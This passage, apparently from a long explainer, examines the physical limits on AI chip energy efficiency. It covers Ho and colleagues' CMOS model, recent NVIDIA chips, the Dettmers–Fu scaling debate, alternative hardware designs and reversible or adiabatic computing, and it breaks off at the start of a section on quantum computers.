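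The main remedy is to use each number many times once it has arrived. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with *n* rows and columns takes about 2*n*³ operations on only 2*n*² numbers, so each number takes part in *n* multiplications. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, pass numbers directly from one multiplier to the next. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, has a new 256-kilobyte memory in each of its 148 processing units to keep intermediate results nearby. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, found that this memory worked best when programs split matrices into 64-by-64 tiles. High-bandwidth memory also helps. According to Hennessy, accessing it takes about a quarter of the power needed to access an ordinary memory module.

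### A model of the limit

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could become if engineers optimised it for energy alone. They add the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

They then give each quantity a range, from barely better than today to about as good as they think possible. They assume 4-bit numbers because these need the least energy and are precise enough for AI.

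| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*ₛ, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | About 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, so that bits stay reliable |
| *N*ₜ, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors; a tenth of them switch, or overheads multiply them by ten |
| *C*ʟ, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Today's value, or a tenth of it |
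| *L*, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | About five times the spacing between transistor gates |
| *N*, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

The tenfold overhead figure comes from the H100, which has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the 4,800 or so that a basic 16-bit multiplier needs.

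Voltage matters a great deal because the energy used in switching rises with its square. Lowering it is difficult because transistors turn off gradually. At room temperature, an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current by a factor of ten. Logic can in theory work at 36 millivolts, but the current when on is then only four times the current when off, which leaves almost no margin for error. Circuits also run more slowly at low voltage, so they leak for longer during each operation. One line of research finds that energy per operation is lowest at around 0.2 volts, while other researchers think practical chips need 0.5 volts.

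Ho and colleagues combined the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each quantity, computes the energy, and repeats this many times. Every factor of ten within a range is equally likely, and an extra step allows for unknown correlations between the quantities. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the range within one standard deviation is about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

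Plugging in the (geometric) midpoint of every range gives about 9 × 10¹⁵, twice the simulated mean. The mean is lower because in most draws either the transistors or the wires turn out worse than average, and the worse of the two dominates the sum. Fixing the voltage at 0.5 volts and leaving the rest at their midpoints gives 3.5 × 10¹⁵, so the disagreement about voltage alone is worth a factor of nearly three. (The published range for wires alone tops out at 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, but the inputs multiply out to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. This looks like a misprint, since the text elsewhere uses 10¹⁹.)

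The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so comparing it with this limit requires a conversion. The size of a simple multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit then becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that 50 to 1,000 times more efficiency is possible. The conversion is shaky because halving the precision on an H100 only doubles the speed. If energy were proportional to the number of bits, the limit would be over 800 times the H100's efficiency.

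The model covers only digital chips that store information as electric charge, erase it freely and keep memory separate from logic. It also excludes engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. A chip that did not meet all of these conditions could exceed the limit.

For chips that do meet the conditions, the estimate is probably too high, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, an operation would take 0.0002 pJ. Fetching one 4-bit number from present-day DRAM takes 20 pJ, as much as 94,000 such operations. Reusing each number spreads that energy over more operations, but in large matrix multiplications, a chip with room for *M* numbers can perform at most roughly √*M* operations for each number it fetches. For 100 megabytes of 4-bit numbers, √*M* is about 14,000, so memory would add 0.0014 pJ per operation, seven times the energy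 included in the estimate. Total efficiency would be around 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. Better transistors alone could not raise that figure, though better memory could.

### The newest chips

The H100 dates from 2022. Rubin, the chip in the Vera Rubin systems that NVIDIA put into full production in 2026, can compute in 4 bits, so it needs no conversion. NVIDIA rates it at 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit FLOP per second. The more prominent figure of 5 × 10¹⁶ applies only to sparse data, where the chip can skip some of the zeros. The specifications don't list the chip's power, but AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a secondary source, gives 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts depending on the setting. This is plausible, since NVIDIA's plan for a 100 MW site has 40,000 chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including everything else at the site.

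Independent measurements of efficiency at 4 bits are scarce. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured 7.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per second on a B200, a Blackwell chip rated at about 10¹⁶. Its design power is 1,000 to 1,200 watts, depending on the version. The B200 row below combines their measured speed with that design power, and the other rows use only ratings.

| Hardware | Precision | FLOP per joule | Room below the Ho estimate |
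|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 bits | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 times |
| Rubin | 16 bits | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 130 to 170 times |
| B200 | 4 bits | 6.4 to 7.7 × 10¹² | 610 to 730 times |
| Rubin | 4 bits | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 240 to 310 times |
| Rubin, whole 100 MW site | 4 bits | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 340 times |

So chips could still improve by a few hundred times at 4 bits, on the model's central estimate. With present memory, the improvement would be about 30 to 40 times, by the calculation above.

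The site figure looks optimistic. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100 and Rubin) account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres. At the 100 MW site, they would account for at least 70% if each ran at 1.8 kilowatts or more. Either the site uses unusually little power for everything else, or the chips will often run below full power, in which case they wouldn't reach their rated speed.

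The energy efficiency of AI chips has been rising quickly by most industries' standards. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the leading AI chips doubled their FLOP per joule every two years, and Epoch still gives the rate as roughly 40% a year. Its older analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found a doubling time of three years for a broader set of GPUs. Computers in general doubled their efficiency every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

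How much rated efficiency improved in the four years from the H100 to Rubin depends on the precision. It rose by only 5 to 12% a year at 16 bits and by about 28 to 36% a year at 8 bits. From the H100's 8-bit arithmetic to Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic, it rose by more than 50% a year. The designers devoted the new silicon mostly to low-precision arithmetic, which was sensible because AI models tolerate it well, but precision can't be halved many more times.

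Actual programs may gain less than the ratings suggest. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that a B200 trained a small language model 1.55 times as fast as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They report 32% better energy efficiency across their tests.

### Dettmers and Fu on whether hardware has run out

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, helped to make low-precision AI practical. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Dettmers argues that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully" and that this will soon stop AI progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything a person can.)

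He argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel, so memory becomes relatively less efficient with each generation. A designer could easily put ten times more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but they would sit idle because memory couldn't supply data fast enough. He also argues that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from one-time improvements, such as 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, circuits specialised for matrices, and high-bandwidth memory. His own research on number formats convinced him that going below 4 bits would only trade memory against speed. Better design of whole racks and data centres could still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

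Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computing. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers could get that computing on a roughly steady budget. Without better GPUs, their budgets have to grow exponentially, and Dettmers thinks this leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at Together AI, replied the same month. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks AI is far from reaching them. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of this. He also notes that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so the effect of the newest chips had yet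 to appear. The two restated their positions in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

The low utilisation that Fu sees as an opportunity is largely a result of the memory problem that Dettmers describes. When a language model writes for a single user, the chip has to read each weight (a number the model learned in training) from memory for just one multiplication and one addition per token. Rubin can perform about 1,800 4-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it would have to process around 450 tokens at once, usually for many different users. Google's TPU has also gained speed faster than memory bandwidth. Between its second and seventh generations, peak speed rose 50-fold and bandwidth 12-fold, by the figures in Hennessy's Stanford slides.

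Dettmers overstates some of the physics. He says that the energy needed to move data grows with the square of distance, but the energy needed to charge a wire grows only in proportion to its length. He also says that memory takes up almost all of a chip's area, but on the second-generation TPU it took up 44% and arithmetic 39%.

His claim about GPUs has not held up so far in 2026. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell chip at 4-bit precision. Its rated gain per joule at the same precision is 1.5 to 2.3 times, about what one would expect from a normal generation. But he seems to be right that lower precision accounts for much of the recent progress, since Rubin improves little on the H100 at 16 bits. Memory is also still lagging. NVIDIA now lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, while AgentWiki gives 22.

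The evidence for Fu is more mixed. His proposal for shorter numbers is catching on, at least for inference. SemiAnalysis reports that most of the setups it tested for DeepSeek V4, a large Chinese model, stored part of the model in 4 bits and part in 8. NVIDIA claims that a Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. The chip's peak efficiency accounts for about a factor of two, so the rest would have to come from memory, networking, software, or the choice of a favourable test. NVIDIA's figure is for one model under one set of conditions, but it would support Fu if independent tests confirmed a gain close to tenfold.

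Fu's training figure implies a one-time gain of at most fivefold. Meta's 40% utilisation for Llama 3.1 suggests that a twofold gain is realistic. The energy savings would be smaller still, because a chip draws less power while it waits for data.

Dettmers's deadline falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to judge that forecast. Scaling has continued, largely through more power. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, while chips improve about 1.4-fold a year. This fits his point that scaling now requires exponentially growing budgets, but that is a financial limit, and he calls further scaling "physically infeasible".

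Energy has also been a minor part of those budgets. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices it makes sense to run the chip fast, at a higher voltage than is most efficient. If electricity became the scarcer resource, operators could get more FLOP per joule by running more chips more slowly.

### Chips that compute differently

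Several alternative designs try to avoid using energy to move data or charge wires. All of them still discard information, so the Landauer limit applies to them.

Digital in-memory computing puts small multipliers inside the memory, next to the bits they need. The chipmaker TSMC reported in 2022 that one such block performed 254 trillion operations per joule, more than ten times Rubin's rating at 4 bits. TSMC measured this on real silicon, but only for a single block, and a complete chip also needs energy to move data between blocks and handle everything that isn't a multiplication. A less radical approach is to keep more data in fast memory on the chip, as the company Groq does. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin and advertises up to 35 times the output per megawatt on models with a trillion weights, a figure it labels as projected.

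Analogue in-memory chips go further and do the arithmetic in the memory cells themselves. Each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance *G*. A voltage *V* across the cell produces a current *GV*, which is a multiplication, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore computes a sum of products in one step, without moving the weights. However, the inputs and outputs usually have to be digital, and the converters use a lot of energy. Higher precision also takes more energy, because each extra bit requires halving the noise relative to the signal. When the noise is thermal, this takes about four times the energy.

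IBM reported in 2023 that an analogue chip with 35 million memory cells reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That is about four times an H100's rating at 8 bits and slightly less than Rubin's at 4 bits, though IBM's chip was made with a much older manufacturing process. The team used five of these chips to run a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights almost as accurately as ordinary software. They needed about three cells per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would take nearly 90,000 chips. Claims of hundredfold savings on large language models are based on simulations.

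Optical chips represent numbers by the brightness or phase of light. Light doesn't have to charge a wire, so most of the energy goes into the laser, the detectors and the conversion to and from electrical signals. Multiplying a list of *n* numbers by an *n* × *n* matrix takes *n*² multiplications but only about 2*n* conversions, so the advantage of optical chips grows with the size of the matrix. Researchers at Cornell showed in 2022 that an optical system could recognise handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy using less than one photon per multiplication, though they counted only the energy of the light.

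Measured efficiency is lower for complete optical systems. The company Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its optical processor ran standard AI models at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, a little over half of an H100's rating. In 2023, a group at Cornell projected that optics could have an energy-efficiency advantage of about 100 times for the largest language models of the time and over 8,000 times for far larger ones, on hardware that nobody had built. But optics is already useful for communication, and Google has used optical switches to connect its TPUs since the fourth generation.

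Thermodynamic computing uses thermal noise as a source of randomness. A conventional chip spends energy to suppress noise, then more energy to generate random numbers when a program needs them. The circuits in a thermodynamic chip fluctuate naturally, and the operator sets the couplings between them so that each state occurs with the desired probability. Reading the state gives a random sample, which image generators and some other AI models need.

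The company Normal Computing built a board with eight coupled circuits and used it to draw random samples and invert small matrices. Another company, Extropic, has built and measured circuits that generate random bits. In 2025 it projected that a full chip of this type could match a GPU on a simple image-generation task with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Extropic based this projection on a simulation of the chip and the sum of its parts' estimated energy use, and the images were tiny. Most operations in a language model multiply matrices rather than draw samples, so language models would have to change a great deal to benefit.

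## Can reversible computing get below the Landauer limit?

A reversible computer still releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases, but because it keeps its information, it can perform many operations for each bit it eventually erases. The Landauer limit therefore doesn't set a minimum energy per operation, although thermal fluctuations do if Norton is right about them. For today's chips, the main attraction is that circuits that avoid erasing bits can recover electrical energy that ordinary chips turn into heat, which is about a million times larger than *kT* ln 2.

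### Logic that loses nothing

IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines an operation as logically reversible if each output could have come from only one input. NOT meets this condition, but AND does not. The Toffoli gate, which Tommaso Toffoli described in 1980, computes AND without losing information. It passes two bits, A and B, through unchanged and flips a third bit, C, if A and B are both 1.

| Input A B C | Output A B C |
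|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

The Toffoli gate takes three bits, A, B and C. It leaves A and B unchanged and flips C only if A and B are both 1. No two inputs give the same output, and applying the gate twice restores the original bits. If C starts as 0, it ends as A AND B. If A and B are set to 1, the gate turns C into NOT C. Engineers can build any logic circuit from AND and NOT, so they can also build it from Toffoli gates.

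But A and B remain afterwards, and a long calculation leaves behind many such values. Landauer considered a machine that kept them all. Its memory would soon fill up, and according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, he gave up on the idea.

In 1973, Bennett found a way for a computer to clear its intermediate results reversibly. The machine runs the program forwards and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards to return the scratch memory to its blank state. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker who walks back along the trail and removes every trace of the trip.

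For example, a circuit can compute A AND B AND C reversibly. One Toffoli gate puts A AND B in a scratch bit, and a second combines the scratch bit with C and puts the answer in an output bit. Repeating the first gate resets the scratch bit to 0 without erasing any information, so the circuit uses three gates instead of two.

At the end of the computation, the machine still holds the input and the answer. Each new answer needs blank memory, and eventually someone will want to reuse the memory that holds the old ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore count resetting memory as an unavoidable loss even for an ideal reversible machine.

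Bennett's method takes about twice as long as the ordinary program, and its scratch memory grows with the number of steps. In 1989 he found a way to use much less memory by taking more time. (Quanta Magazine reverses this trade, describing it as saving time by using more memory.) The 1989 version divides the program into segments, saves a checkpoint after each, and clears old checkpoints along the way by running segments backwards.

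For a program with 1,024 segments, the 1973 method takes about 2,050 segment runs, counting forwards and backwards, and stores 1,024 checkpoints. If the machine works through the segments in groups of 32 and clears each group's checkpoints before starting the next, it takes 3,969 runs but never holds more than 63 checkpoints. The version that stores the fewest checkpoints advances two segments, clears the checkpoint between them, and treats the pair as one larger segment, then pairs those larger segments in the same way until it covers the whole program. This needs only 11 checkpoints but 59,049 segment runs, about 58 times as many as the ordinary program.

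### Charging a wire slowly

Reversible logic would save little energy on ordinary CMOS hardware, where charging a wire wastes ½*CV*² however good the transistors are. Adiabatic switching avoids this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually. The voltage on the wire follows the supply closely, so the voltage across the transistor's resistance *R* stays small. Moving a charge *CV* in a time *t* takes a current *CV*/*t*, and the heat is

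$$I^2Rt = \left(\frac{CV}{t}\right)^2 Rt = \frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

The formula holds when *t* is much longer than *RC*, which is roughly the time the wire would take to charge from a fixed supply. When the supply voltage ramps down again, the charge flows back into the supply.

Halving the speed of a reversible chip halves the energy it uses per operation. Its power use falls to a quarter, because it performs half as many operations at half the energy each. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing in London, gives this factor of four in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025). Twice as many chips running at half the speed therefore produce the same output with half the electricity.

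Adiabatic switching is also a reason to make the logic reversible. To recover the charge on a wire with little loss, the circuit has to connect the wire to a supply at the same voltage, which is *V* if the wire holds a 1 and zero if it holds a 0. Something elsewhere in the circuit therefore has to indicate which bit the wire holds. If the circuit has already discarded that information, it may connect the wire at the wrong voltage, and the charge then flows suddenly and its energy turns into heat. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore wastes about *CV*², roughly a million times *kT* ln 2. Reversibility thus becomes useful long before chips approach the Landauer limit.

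Slower isn't always better, because transistors leak current for as long as they have power. Thornton writes the loss in a real circuit as

$$E(t) \approx \frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2 + E_\text{fixed} + P_\text{leak}\,t$$

The fixed term covers losses that don't depend on speed, for instance because a transistor doesn't conduct until its gate voltage passes a threshold. The total is lowest when the first and last terms are equal, at

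$$t = \sqrt{\frac{RC \cdot CV^2}{P_\text{leak}}}$$

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 ordinary chips that each draw 1 kilowatt, nearly all of it for switching. Suppose also that an adiabatic chip with ramps lasting 10*RC* has the same output as an ordinary one. It loses 0.1*CV*² each time it charges a wire instead of 0.5*CV*², so it draws 200 watts. Each chip leaks 0.02 watts. The example ignores fixed losses and losses in the power supply.

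| Design | Chips for the same output | Switching loss (kW) | Leakage (kW) | Total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| Adiabatic, *t* = 10*RC* | 1,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Adiabatic, *t* = 100*RC* | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 20.2 |
| Adiabatic, *t* = 1,000*RC* | 100,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Adiabatic, *t* = 10,000*RC* | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 20.2 |

The best design uses 1/250 as much energy as the ordinary chips but needs 100 times as many chips. Running even slower, with a million chips, would use more energy because the added leakage would exceed the savings from the lower speed. If each chip leaked 2 watts instead, the best design would use 10,000 chips and draw 40 kilowatts in total, about 1/25 as much as the ordinary chips.

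More generally, Michael Frank, a senior scientist at Vaire who has worked on reversible chips since the 1990s, wrote on Hacker News (as mikepfrank) that the best possible saving is on the order of the square root of the transistors' on/off ratio (how much better they conduct when on than when off). The example in effect assumes a ratio of a million. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) found that the saving depends heavily on leakage. It was about ten times with a pessimistic model of 32-nanometre transistors, but they predicted up to 10,000 times with low-leakage ones.

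### Losses outside the formula

A power supply that ramps smoothly up and down also uses energy. Designers usually want a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth between an inductor and a capacitor. A resonator with quality factor *Q* loses 2π/*Q* of its stored energy each cycle. Frank's group at Sandia National Laboratories designed one that adds several sine waves to make a trapezoid, which has the flat tops and straight ramps that the logic needs. Frank and Edwards (2023) report in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* that its *Q* was about 3,000 in simulations with a simple load, which means a loss of about 0.2% per cycle. They say the design still needs more detailed simulations and a prototype.

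Adiabatic logic has overheads too. Most designs carry each bit on a pair of wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Thornton notes that an adiabatic circuit charges its wires in every cycle, while an ordinary circuit uses switching energy only when a value changes. Suppose a tenth of the wires in an ordinary circuit change in each cycle. An adiabatic circuit charges and discharges one wire of each pair in every cycle, so it would make 20 times as many transitions, and the fivefold saving at 10*RC* would become a fourfold loss. This is a serious drawback for a general-purpose processor, and Thornton thinks adiabatic logic suits repetitive arithmetic that keeps the hardware busy.

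*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) suggests that the supply may be the easier half of the problem. It simulated a common adiabatic design in a modern manufacturing process. At 3 gigahertz, the simplest gate's energy use with an imperfect supply was within 2% of its use with a perfect sine wave. But the simulations showed extra losses in the gates themselves. One came from threshold voltages, another from charging an output unnecessarily, and a third grew with the complexity of the logic.

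### What engineers have built

Saed Younis and Tom Knight at MIT designed the first fully adiabatic CMOS logic suitable for general computing in 1993, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2022). Frank joined the MIT group as a student two years later and published a related design, called 2LAL, in 2000. The group's prototype chips worked, but extra components and longer wiring offset some of the energy savings. Frank later led a research programme at Sandia that simulated 2LAL circuits and completed the design of a test chip in 2020.

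Frank and Edwards modelled how much adiabatic switching could gain in future CMOS chips, comparing designs that gave off the same heat per square centimetre. With 2022 transistors at standard voltages, adiabatic circuits switched up to 21 times as often as ordinary ones, but only at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, whereas an H100 gives off nearly 90. By these figures, an adiabatic chip would need roughly 20 times the H100's silicon area to match its output, but would use about a twentieth of the power.

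With 2028-era transistors and the best voltage for each design, the gain rose to 104 times. It was about 400 times when both designs ran at the voltage that suited adiabatic logic. These results were preliminary, and the model left out one kind of leakage and all the overheads of reversible design. Von Hippel cites theoretical estimates of up to 4,000 times. In his post, Frank traces that number to the same analysis and says it includes some benefit from future improvements in transistors as well as from reversibility.

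Vaire has gone furthest towards a product. In May 2025 it announced energy savings of 50%, but Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show*, explains that this figure came from a simulation of the resonator and that the chips had not yet arrived from the factory. Vaire tested the first chip, Ice River, that August, and it used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank said it was the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board resonating power supply.

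More detail comes from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a trade-press report. It isn't a very reliable source. It dates the announcement to March 2025, before the tests, and turns a factor of 1.77 into "177 fold" in a heading. It reports that Ice River ran at 500 megahertz, with an energy recovery factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy used in the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle:

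$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{recovery factor}}$$

The capacitors therefore recovered 44% of their energy and the adder 29%. The second figure agrees with the 30% in Science News.

The significance of Vaire's result depends on what it compared the adder with. Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts, told Kahn that a significant result would be to beat a conventional chip that performs the same computation with standard circuits and a conventional clock. Science News describes roughly that comparison, but Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Vaire compared the resonator with an ordinary square-wave driver. If both drove the same reversible adder, the test showed that the resonator recycles energy, but not that the adder beats an ordinary one, which needs fewer transistors.

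The chip had no processor or large memory. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised to concentrate on the resonator. Even if accurate, a factor of 1.41 is about what AI chips gain in a year of ordinary progress. The result matters mainly because it could be a first step. Vaire says its second chip will concentrate on the logic, and it hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described Vaire's hardware as a promising component that would have to be followed by further demonstrators.

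Superconducting circuits could lose much less energy, because their wires have practically no resistance to a steady current. The best developed adiabatic type, AQFP (adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron), uses loops of superconductor interrupted by thin barriers called Josephson junctions. *Zeptojoule Computing* gives a simulated loss of 0.58 zeptojoules (5.8 × 10⁻²² joules) per switch at 4 kelvin, about 15 times the Landauer limit at that temperature. Cooling with an ideal refrigerator would raise the total energy to 75 times that loss, but the most efficient CMOS gates use over 2,000 times more than this total. Real refrigerators need several times more energy than an ideal one.

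The measurements only show that the loss is below 5.8 femtojoules, which is ten million times the simulated value and more than many ordinary gates use. The largest AQFP system so far is a 4-bit microprocessor. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) proposes superconducting logic that would recycle 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. That figure accounts for losses in the logic and in the resistors that damp unwanted oscillations, but not for the energy used for refrigeration.

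### How much of a neural network could run in reverse?

Neural networks are a good match for reversible hardware. Their operations can run in parallel, so slow chips are tolerable. Their most common operation, multiplying a weight by an input and adding the product to a running total, is also almost reversible already. Since the weight and the input remain afterwards, subtracting the same product restores the old total.

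This works exactly with whole numbers if the total has enough bits. The multiplier has to compute the product in scratch memory, add it to the total and then uncompute it, which roughly doubles the work. Floating-point addition is harder because it rounds the result. A reversible chip would have to store the bits lost in rounding or erase them.

Other steps do lose information. One common function in neural networks replaces every negative number with zero. The chip can keep the original numbers, but it eventually has to clear them from memory. It can do this by running the whole network backwards after each answer, using Bennett's method, or by erasing the activations (the numbers passed between layers).

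A rough estimate suggests that erasing the activations would waste little energy. A model that uses 10¹² FLOP per token has about 500 billion weights. Suppose it has 100 layers and each produces 200,000 16-bit numbers per token. Erasing all of these numbers takes 3.2 × 10⁸ bit erasures, whereas an ordinary chip makes between 10¹³ and 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per token (10 to 344 per FLOP). Each activation takes part in thousands of multiplications, so a chip with reversible multipliers could discard every activation and still make at least 30,000 times fewer erasures. Even if each erasure wasted a million times the Landauer minimum, the total would be about a millionth of a joule per token, compared with around 1.8 joules for present hardware.

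Inputs, answers and random numbers used to choose tokens add very little to this. Correcting errors also leaves a record of which bits were wrong, which the machine must erase. But if one bit in a million flips, the record contains only about 0.00002 bits of information per bit checked.

In training, the chip also overwrites the weights, but large training runs typically process millions of tokens before changing each weight once. Each token takes about six operations per weight, so the chip performs tens of millions of operations for every weight it overwrites. It also has to keep the activations for longer, because it needs them to calculate how the weights should change.

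Vaire plans to build reversibility into its chips and keep an ordinary interface to the outside, so that programmers don't have to write reversible software. Data that crosses the interface will lose its history, but by the estimate above, that dissipates little energy if most of the arithmetic stays inside.

Memory is the harder problem. Arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of an H100's energy, so most of the rest would need adiabatic treatment too. This should be possible for on-chip wires, since the same formula applies to them, but reading ordinary DRAM wastes energy in the usual way.

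### Is the saving worth the extra hardware?

Chips cost much more than the electricity they use, which is probably the best argument against running them slowly. Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100, a chip that cost about $30,000, imply an electricity price of about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the example above, replacing 1,000 ordinary chips with 1,000 adiabatic ones saves 800 kilowatts, worth $3.5 million over five years at that price, so the operator could afford up to $3,500 extra per chip. Going from 1,000 adiabatic chips to 10,000 saves another 180 kilowatts, worth about $790,000 over the same period, or less than $90 for each of the 9,000 additional chips.

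At today's prices, a modest slowdown might save enough energy to pay for the extra chips, but the slowdown needed for hundredfold savings almost certainly wouldn't. An operator limited to a megawatt of grid power might still buy more chips to get five times the computing from it.

Advocates also reply that cooler chips need less cooling equipment and can sit closer together, perhaps in stacks many layers thick, which would shorten the wires between them. Vaire says its technology needs slightly more silicon area and has a lower maximum speed. Such a small increase in area seems inconsistent with Frank and Edwards' model if energy use is to fall more than a few-fold. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing in more chips to make up for slow speeds raises the cost, and he expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

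Other sceptics accept adiabatic switching but doubt that reversible logic adds much to it. In a Hacker News discussion, *Reversible computing escapes the lab* (2025), a user called colanderman, who designs and simulates adiabatic circuits, estimated that reversibility would save perhaps 20% of the energy still used after adiabatic switching. Frank took this to mean 20 percentage points. He replied that if adiabatic switching alone saved 79% of the energy and reversibility raised this to 99%, energy use would fall from 21% to 1% of the original, a 21-fold improvement. Under colanderman's estimate, the saving would rise only from 79% to about 83%.

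Their disagreement is mostly about speed. In colanderman's example, erasing information accounts for 4.2 of the remaining 21 percentage points, and resistance accounts for the other 16.8. Running ten times slower would cut the resistive loss to 1.7 points but leave the erasure loss unchanged. Ignoring leakage, an irreversible circuit would then use 5.9% of the original energy and a reversible one 1.7%. At a hundredth of the speed, the irreversible circuit would use about 26 times as much energy as the reversible one. So colanderman is right about fast circuits, and reversible logic becomes essential only for chips that run slowly enough to make very large savings.

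Such chips are also laborious to design. Thornton found that engineers still do this largely by hand, and he could find no automatic tool that converted ordinary logic into reversible circuits with saving energy as the main goal. He released an open-source one in August 2026. Its optional optimisation steps improved 15 of 19 test circuits that he had not used in developing it, but they typically cut energy by only 9% compared with the tool's default design. His energy figures also leave out the losses in generating the power clock.

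## Would quantum computers need less energy, and how fast can any computer run?

Quantum logic is reversible because an isolated quantum system never loses information about its past. But on one current design, a quantum gate takes about a billion times as much energy as a FLOP on an efficient supercomputer. A quantum computer can therefore save energy only on problems it solves in far fewer steps than a conventional computer.

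### Reversible gates in an irreversible machine

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Until someone measures it, its state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which works equally well backwards. Every quantum gate therefore has an inverse that restores the earlier state, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for the gates themselves. Measuring a qubit at the end of a computation destroys the superposition and gives a plain 0 or 1. The limit does apply here, because the machine eventually has to erase the record and reset the qubit.

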